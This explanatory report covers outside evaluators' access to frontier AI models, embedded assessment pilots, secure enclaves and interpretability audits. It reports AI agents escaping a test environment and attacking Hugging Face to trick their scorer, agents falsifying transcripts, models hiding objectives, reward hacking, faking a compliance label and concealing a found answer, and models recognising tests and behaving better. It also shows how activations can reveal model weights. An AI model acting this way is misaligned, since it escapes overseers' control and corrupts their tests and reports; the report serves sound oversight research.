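The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have seen more than most outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of their safety filters and details of the filters' design, scores and known weaknesses. This helped the institutes attack the safeguards around a model, but it didn't show them the model's activations. To repeat its vLLM-Lens lie-detection tests on GPT or Claude, the UK institute would need the developer's agreement and hooks that work in the developer's software.

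Independent evaluators usually test a model through a programming interface, often before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) reported that most third-party evaluation still worked this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

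Anyone other than the developer and its chosen evaluators can test only the released product, with its safeguards on. If it refuses to answer a dangerous question, the tester can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter stopped it. Limits on the number of requests can also make it hard to collect enough answers for reliable statistics. Some developers have let customers see token probabilities or fine-tune a model through the interface, but neither reveals the model's activations. The public depends on reports by developers and their chosen evaluators to learn what happens inside.

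### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code sets terms for the teams that evaluate a model, who can all be the developer's own staff, and further terms for independent outsiders.

Charnock and colleagues discussed these terms in their January paper. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results, where these suit the risk and the method. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Under Appendix 3.2, a developer may provide activations or more flexible fine-tuning to reduce the risk that a test fails to reveal what a model can do, perhaps because the model is deliberately underperforming.

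Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The separate Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release, requires developers to give external evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering).

The Code requires "appropriate" access for outsiders, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, the minimum for an outside evaluator is therefore black-box access (AL1), though they stress that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply. An evaluator could argue for more access, since external evaluations fall under the same appendix as internal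 ones. But a developer that let its own team read activations and gave outsiders only text could still plausibly claim to comply.

The standard also depends partly on what developers already do, because the Code defines best practice as what model providers generally accept. As long as no developer gives outsiders white-box access, such access can't be best practice. If several developers began to offer it, the others would find it harder to call black-box access appropriate.

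Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its requirement to publish a safety framework, and could do much of this work from documents.

### The first embedded evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with four developers in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal model, the model's raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which confidential details could appear in the public version. METR assessed companies rather than single products, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a model release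 was near.

The pilot covered models that the public couldn't use, which matters because developers use their strongest systems internally before releasing them. But METR still studied what the models wrote, and it does not mention activations in its account of what the companies provided.

In March, one METR employee also spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff.

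The next investigation followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. The evaluators could not query the model involved or rerun it under different conditions, so they could not probe or steer it.

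On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will test models, their alignment and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio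 is another evaluator.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators should have no equity in the developer they assess. Even without equity, an evaluator building a large business around a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

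The phrase "employee-like" is also vague about internals, because an employee in sales and a researcher who studies activations have very different access. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues propose the more precise standard that evaluators should see as much as the developer's senior alignment researchers or the staff who do similar risk assessments, including activations if those people use them.

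### OpenAI's November pilot

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main access | Activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, some researchers | Not listed |
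| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software | Yes |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Text sampled from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Not listed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Not listed |

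Access to a checkpoint may not include access to its activations. Anyone who can run code on a checkpoint can read them, but METR's terms refer to "sampling" checkpoints, which means generating text from them. Apollo will also receive tools and computing power for its own tests, but the list does not mention tools for reading activations.

Apollo Research's team is the largest whose size is public. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will ask whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't object to a finding just because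 it is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before publishing anything it learns from an employee. It can tell readers when OpenAI refuses and how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot by the nonprofit research lab, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and office space.

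Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This last restriction is serious. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the possibility that some of the most severe risks could arise during internal use, long before release, as a main reason to embed evaluators. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but only OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board will receive those results.

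Goodfire's role comes closest to white-box access. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse what happens within models during training. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

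The January finding needs an update because at least one outside team now has an agreement to study the internals of a closed frontier model. But the agreement's announced purpose is to help the developer improve training, and the team doesn't have to deliver a verdict that a regulator or customer could use. The three assessors whose questions are closer to an audit's have announced access mainly to text, records and people.

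### Is this employee-level access?

Critics argue that the pilot falls well short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

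Von Arx values conversations with staff because they show evaluators what they are missing. Evaluators who receive only the records they request have to know which records exist. Employees might mention a failed experiment or a gap in monitoring that evaluators would not think to ask about.

OpenAI defends the depth of the access. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, choosing those that matter most for assessing key safety claims. Its spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

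Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it fails to meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling an easier promise, the companies' pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. OpenAI may have begun cautiously because the industry lacks standards, but "employee-like" already sets a standard, and ordinary employees can talk to colleagues and read internal messages. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still meet the pledge later. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

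The dispute is mostly about access to employees and internal messages, though, and OpenAI could satisfy these critics without giving anyone access to a model's activations. An evaluator with access to the company's Slack might learn that a probe had found something worrying, but would still need separate permission to run the probe.

### Why developers hold back

Developers worry most that someone will steal their weights and trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that even grey-box access can reveal a model's design, and that activations and gradients could help someone recover its weights.

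At the last step, a language model multiplies a vector h by a table U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = U h

The length of h is the model's width, d. Every list of scores is a combination of the d columns of U, so at most d lists can be independent. Someone can therefore find the width by collecting the full lists for many different prompts and counting how many are independent. For a model with a width of 4,096, about 5,000 prompts would be enough. Developers can make this harder by returning only the few highest scores.

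Activations can reveal much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last step of each MLP multiplies 14,336 neurons by the table W₂. Suppose that a hook saves the neurons and the MLP's output for 14,336 tokens. If the neurons for each token form one column of a table A, and the outputs form the columns of Y, then

Y = W₂A, so W₂ = YA⁻¹

as long as the columns of A are independent. The saved activations take up only about half a gigabyte, and apart from rounding errors they determine all 59 million weights in W₂. An evaluator who could run any hook and take away the results could therefore rebuild parts of the model without copying the weight file. De facto white-box access protects the weights only if the developer also controls what leaves the building.

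Embedded evaluators may also overhear plans unrelated to the assessment, or take their knowledge to a competitor. Their notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Outside evaluators also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff.

Other industries have dealt with similar problems. In patent lawsuits, experts read a company's source code on secured computers and leave without copies. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year after leaving the job before taking paid work at a bank they supervised. OpenAI's pilot uses several of these methods, including a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods. These measures can reduce the risk of a leak, but the developer still has to trust the people who have seen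 its secrets.

### Secure enclaves

A technical alternative would let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights. A secure enclave is a protected computing environment whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post for the enclave company Tinfoil, describe how an audit could use one. They call the arrangement a "verifiable clean room". It works roughly like this:

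1. The developer and the auditor agree on the software that will run.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key stored in the chip.
3. Both sides check the fingerprint. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends its test data and code.
4. The enclave decrypts everything internally, runs the tests and releases only the kinds of result that both sides agreed on.

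The auditor keeps its secrets too. If a developer saw the test questions in advance, it could train the model to pass them.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an audit system of this kind. It would let auditors save activations, steer the model, study which experts process each token, and calculate how each part of the input affects the output. Controls on outgoing data would restrict what auditors could take away.

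To test whether this is practical, Pour Demain ran vLLM-Lens in an enclave on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time. GLM-5.1's own figure was 33.4%. The higher one appears to come from a second model, which they don't name but for which they give detailed timings:

| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Added time |
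|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM-Lens, without CUDA Graphs | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The middle row has no interpretability hooks, yet its overhead is almost as high as with vLLM-Lens. Most of the overhead therefore comes from turning off CUDA Graphs, the recorded GPU operations that ordinary hooks can't work with. The enclave hardly slows the GPU's calculations, but it encrypts the traffic between the GPU and the main processor. Without CUDA Graphs, the processor sends hundreds of instructions for every token, and encrypting each one adds time. With CUDA Graphs on, the overhead for GLM-5.1 was only 6.7%.

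These percentages compare each set-up with the same set-up outside an enclave, but an auditor might care more about the comparison with normal use. In the detailed timings, vLLM-Lens in an enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as ordinary vLLM. Most of that delay also occurs outside an enclave. Auditors could tolerate it when running a few thousand prompts, but it would probably be too slow for continuous monitoring of a popular product. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off CUDA Graphs only for the layers with hooks. Newer tools that work with CUDA Graphs on, such as OrigaMI and the latest vLLM Hook, might also help, but someone would have to test them in an enclave.

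The test shows that a very large model can run in an enclave with hooks attached, with a tolerable slowdown. But GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test put no secrets at risk. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to put its own model code and serving software into the enclave, and might regard even the size of those files as confidential. The largest models may also need several servers, whereas this test used eight GPUs. And vLLM-Lens normally reads and steers only the residual stream, so the timings don't show how long the other analyses in Pour Demain's design would take.

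An auditor would also need proof that the model in the enclave is the one that customers use. The hardware can confirm which files it loaded, but to link those files to a live product, the auditor needs either a matching fingerprint from the developer's ordinary servers or an inspector who can check those servers.

The hardest problem may be deciding what can leave the enclave. The calculation with W₂ shows that a developer can't safely release unlimited activations. It could release only a probe's scores, which would suit an auditor who arrives with a finished probe and a fixed question. But interpretability researchers usually write new code to follow up on what they find. If the developer has to approve every new piece of code and every type of output, it can still limit the investigation.

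## What do audits find with access to internals that they miss without it?

Auditors who read a model's activations have found signs that it recognised a safety test without saying so, and have traced odd behaviour to causes that they could not see in its answers. But in other comparisons, questioning the model carefully or reading the transcript closely has worked as well as or better than using internal tools.

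### Unspoken awareness of a test

A safety test is misleading if the model recognises it and behaves better than it otherwise would. Auditors can look for this in the model's answers and chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic looked for both stated and unstated signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognized it was being tested, and describes the results in the model's system card, a safety report on a new model. An automated auditor put the model through many simulated conversations, and Anthropic removed those that openly mentioned testing. It then used an activation describer, the half of a natural language autoencoder that turns an activation into words, to read the activation at the colon after "Assistant", which marks the start of each of the model's turns. Anthropic graded both the description and the model's written response for references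 to a test.

| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the written response only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites the 6.5% and 0.8% as a reason to give outside evaluators access to activations. The table shows that an auditor who read only the text would have missed most of the flagged turns, but also that the describer missed about three quarters of the turns in which the model mentioned a test (0.8 of 1.1 percentage points). The describer may have missed some of these because it read an activation from before the model had written its response.

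Some of the 6.5% may be false alarms. To check, Anthropic ran the describer on about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, and it flagged seven, or roughly 0.3%. Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in real conversations with higher stakes, which look more like safety tests.

A larger figure, 16%, comes from a different model and a different measure. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that activation descriptions showed signs of awareness in 16% of cases in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The model was Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain that they read 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the whole transcript as aware if any one description referred to a test. With 50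 readings, even rare errors add up. If each reading had an independent false-alarm rate of p, the share of transcripts wrongly flagged would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

which is about 5% when p is one in a thousand. In practice, the method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests. The 16% is therefore well above the level of noise, but it can't be compared with the 6.5%, which counts single turns.

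Nobody can directly check what a model "believes" about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings moved in the expected direction. Signs of awareness became more common when they steered the model towards a representation of being in a test, and less common when they steered it away. Making test prompts look more realistic also tended to reduce these signs. The readings can therefore help auditors compare two tests, but a score of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

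The method failed in one case, a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model mentioned suspecting a test more often than the describer detected that suspicion. The describer covered only fifty tokens of a response thousands of tokens long, but even tokens right next to the model's remark produced descriptions with no sign of awareness. An auditor therefore can't treat the absence of such signs as evidence that the model has not recognised a test.

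Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that asking the model afterwards whether a transcript came from a test could be a simpler way to track its awareness of being tested. They prefer using activations because a deceptive model could lie, and because the question might prompt the model to notice clues it had overlooked.

### Does awareness change the results?

A model's unspoken awareness of being tested matters most to an audit if it changes what the model does. To test this, Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from directions associated with tests and monitoring, then repeated its behavioural audits. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 did without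 steering.

The ordinary tests had therefore probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was, and Anthropic needed control over the activations to find this out. Another possible explanation is that the direction representing "this is a test" overlaps with general suspicion, so removing it could make the model more trusting of harmful requests even if it had never recognised the test.

Apollo Research and OpenAI found a larger effect in OpenAI's o3 model by editing its chain of thought rather than its activations. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary users can't edit a closed model's reasoning, so this method still requires special access, but much less than steering does. It works only on test awareness that the model writes down.

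### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an experiment in which they knew what an audit should find. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed errors, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then taught it to act on 47 of these and hide the reason.

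*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different access searched for the objective and three found it. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access explains the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that success in this earlier work relied crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented study and can be searched without access to the model's activations.

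Later versions of the experiment use AI agents as auditors, because agents can repeat the search many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings.

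Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then took away the training data. Agents with an activation describer found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the describer, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is some of the best evidence that internal access can reveal what questioning misses, though the agents still usually failed.

The describer helped agents recognise that the odd behaviours, such as the chocolate, had a common cause. It did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found, which they could already discover by talking to the model. When agents could search the early training documents, which included the invented study, they often found the study almost immediately and gained nothing from the describer.

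The result also depended on which layer the describer read. The researchers chose one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a relevant feature. Describers trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read, and would have to train describers on several or risk choosing the wrong one.

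Interpretability tools have also helped to explain a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched to it. This led researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

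### AuditBench

Results from one hidden objective are weak evidence of how internal tools perform in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained two models on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained every model not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them.

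An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set included ordinary chat, and most added one other tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% |
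| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't use activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a question. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, which can reveal what kind of conversation it was trained on. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. A second AI model produced many varied prompts for each tool. Without that help, all three did about as well as chat alone.

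The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation in words. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while automated text completion reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training, the internal tools averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points below chat alone.

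Internal tools helped the agent find some behaviours, including scepticism about AI regulation. In the easiest group of models, it identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 attempts with automated prefilling or text completion. For another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped, while the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts with user sampling.

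The comparison may understate what activations can reveal. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle read activations from only 50 general prompts, so they could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in a particular context. The agent also made poor use of good evidence. In models that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE found features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

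Questioning a model also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. That doesn't show that reading activations would have been enough. AuditBench's best tools are black-box, but an outside auditor would need the developer to allow prefilling or raw text completion, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer.

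AuditBench's models are also artificial. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in its activations, so real faults that develop gradually may be harder to find with internal tools than the faults in AuditBench's models.

### Internal tools against the transcript

An auditor who already has a transcript may learn little more from the activations that produced it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviours that arose naturally rather than ones researchers had planted.

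In one example, the proposed explanation for a model's coding error was that two parameters had misleading names. If this is right, renaming the parameters should make the error less common, which the researchers could check by changing the prompt, collecting 30 new responses and counting the errors. They used thousands of such investigations to build a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. In some versions, it could also consult an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times.

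None of the tools helped the predictors make better predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which the transcript already showed, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, point out that their test differs from a real audit. Most of the behaviours were simple, and anyone able to query the model could find the right answer by running the experiment. Auditors tend to use internal tools on harder questions, such as whether a model knew it was hiding something. Even so, the researchers conclude that claims about causes based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence". They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare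 the tools with a plain reading of the transcript.

Two cases from the Mythos Preview system card show why that comparison matters. In the first, the model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used them anyway and put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top. The activation descriptions referred to tricking a grader, though anyone reading the script could see the false label and suspect the same thing.

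In the second case, the model accidentally came across the answer to its task and hid the fact. Its written reasoning already revealed the concealment, since it planned a margin of error that would look "tight but not implausibly tight". It would have been harder to tell from the text alone whether the model had really found the answer by accident. The activations suggest that it had, because no features related to wrongdoing were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer.

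### Monitoring for reward hacking

Internal tools can also be useful because they are fast. An audit might look for reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by tampering with the tests. Agents produce far too much text for people to check, and having a second language model read all of it is slow and expensive. A probe needs only a short calculation on activations the agent's model has already computed.

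Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes such a monitor. The researchers compared activations from simple, artificial examples of code with and without cheating, and took the difference between the averages:

v = average h when cheating − average h when not cheating

A basic monitor can then score a new activation h by computing v · h, which is high when h points in the same direction as v. Goodfire reports that its probes work well on data unlike their training data and catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss.

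Goodfire also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three benchmarks and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Its definition is broad and includes copying a memorised solution when the model was told to solve the problem independently. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it benefits if developers adopt monitors like these.

To judge a monitor, an auditor needs to know how many cases it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Whether those error rates are acceptable depends partly on how common the problem is. Suppose a hypothetical probe catches 90% of reward hacking and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If half of 1,000 runs involve reward hacking, the probe raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones. If only one run in 1,000 does, it raises about 50 false alarms for each real case.

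Probes don't always work well on new material. Anthropic built one for Mythos Preview from artificial prompts, some of which stated that the situation was a test. On the audit transcripts, the probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the activation describer. Neither tool is fully reliable, so the disagreement doesn't show which was wrong, but an auditor with only one of them would have flagged different transcripts depending on which it was.

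A strong signal can also have more than one meaning. When Anthropic amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in Mythos Preview, the model became less likely to search for passwords and other credentials, because it more often refused the task as unsafe. A monitor that treated this feature as a sign of bad intentions could flag a model that was about to refuse.

### The Hugging Face break-in

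The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much auditors can learn from text. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew mainly on the agents' message board and on transcripts with raw chains of thought, neither of which contains activations. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

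About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR calls HPIM, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could not query HPIM, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

The team could still answer many of its questions from the text without using activations, including why the agents attacked. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

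However, the written record was not fully reliable, because some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it saw were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents made little effort to falsify their chains of thought, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them.

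The AI agents that read most of the material for METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did some of the attackers. These readers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that the readers had misled it.

This investigation can't show whether activations would have changed any of the findings. Some important questions were outside its agreed scope, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. To test whether they would have done something worse, investigators would need to run HPIM again in new situations, with or without hooks. They could also recompute many of the original activations by passing the saved transcripts through the model's weights, though gaps in the transcripts would limit this. Both would require OpenAI to restore access to the model.

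## How much scrutiny do image, speech and robot models get?

METR could work out much of what happened in the Hugging Face attack because the agents had written down their reasoning. A robot arm that drops a cup usually leaves only a video and a log of its movements, so it is more useful to look inside the model that controls it. Researchers have begun to do this and have also built tools for models that process images, speech and video. But these tools are newer than those for text and cover fewer models, and most robot studies use the same few open-weight models. No outsider appears to have published a study of the internals of a commercial robot or driverless car in service.

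### From images to movements

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that can also take images. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a vector v. A small network called a connector then converts v to the length that the language model expects:

p = connector(v)

The language model receives a single sequence, usually with the image tokens before the word tokens. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note in *LatentLens* that a connector with one linear layer can be enough for it to process the image tokens, even if the language model's weights stay frozen.

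A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA, which has seven billion weights, outputs these movements as tokens. It divides the range of each kind of movement into 256 bins and picks one bin at a time, much as a language model picks one word at a time.

Other VLAs output continuous numbers. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a separate "action expert" that starts with random numbers and refines them into a short series of movements. If A is the current draft and o is what the robot sees and has been told to do, each refinement step computes

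A ← A + δ v(A, o)

where v is now the correction that the expert predicts and δ is the step size. If δ is 0.1, the expert runs ten times for each series of movements.

Robot models such as π0.5 are small by the standards of language models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) reports that π0.5 has an image encoder with 0.4 billion weights, a language model with 2.6 billion and an action expert with 0.3 billion. Wulff and Cangelosi used one A100 GPU for all their experiments on π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7.

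Researchers can attach hooks to every part of a vision-language-action model (VLA), but a hook on the action expert runs again at each refinement step, as in a diffusion language model. A hook library built for language models may also cover only the language model in the middle of the VLA, not the encoder or the action expert.

### Reading image patches as words

The logit lens, which applies a language model's final scoring step to an earlier layer, works on text because the model has learned to predict the next word at every position. When developers train a vision-language model on captions, they usually score only its predictions of the caption's words, so the training doesn't require the activation at an image token to resemble a word.

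Krojer and colleagues tested three ways of reading image tokens in 15 vision-language models. They took the five best-matching words for each token and had GPT-5 judge whether any fitted the picture. On average across models and layers, the logit lens produced a fitting word for 24% of image tokens, a comparison with the model's input vocabulary for 32%, and their own method, LatentLens, for 68%. LatentLens compares the image token with the activations of words inside about three million captions. For a patch showing a building, for example, it found the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories.

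The older methods therefore scored low largely because they compared image tokens with the wrong set of vectors. But the 68% figure is based on a lenient test, because only one of five words had to fit, and that word could describe something elsewhere in the picture.

A correct description also doesn't show how the model uses the information. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that in VLMs where each token draws only on earlier ones, an image token can't draw on a question that comes after it. Its activation is therefore the same whatever the user asks. An auditor can use that activation to check what information the model has encoded, but has to look at later tokens to find out what the model does with it.

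An image encoder on its own has no vocabulary. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) explain that words come from a fixed list while image patches vary continuously, and that developers rarely train encoders to predict a next token. Researchers therefore interpret an encoder's features by looking at the images that activate them most. The action expert in π0.5 poses a similar problem because it outputs a set of numbers. Researchers can interpret its features by comparing them with the robot's recorded position and movements.

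### VLM-Lens and Prisma

Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, introduced VLM-Lens, a toolkit that covers 16 base vision-language models (VLMs) and more than 30 variants, including versions of LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, InternVL, Molmo and Pixtral. They knew of no earlier VLM toolkit that supported more than one model, and said that extending TransformerLens to VLMs would take substantial engineering. Different VLMs need conflicting versions of the same software, so VLM-Lens provides a separate installation for each.

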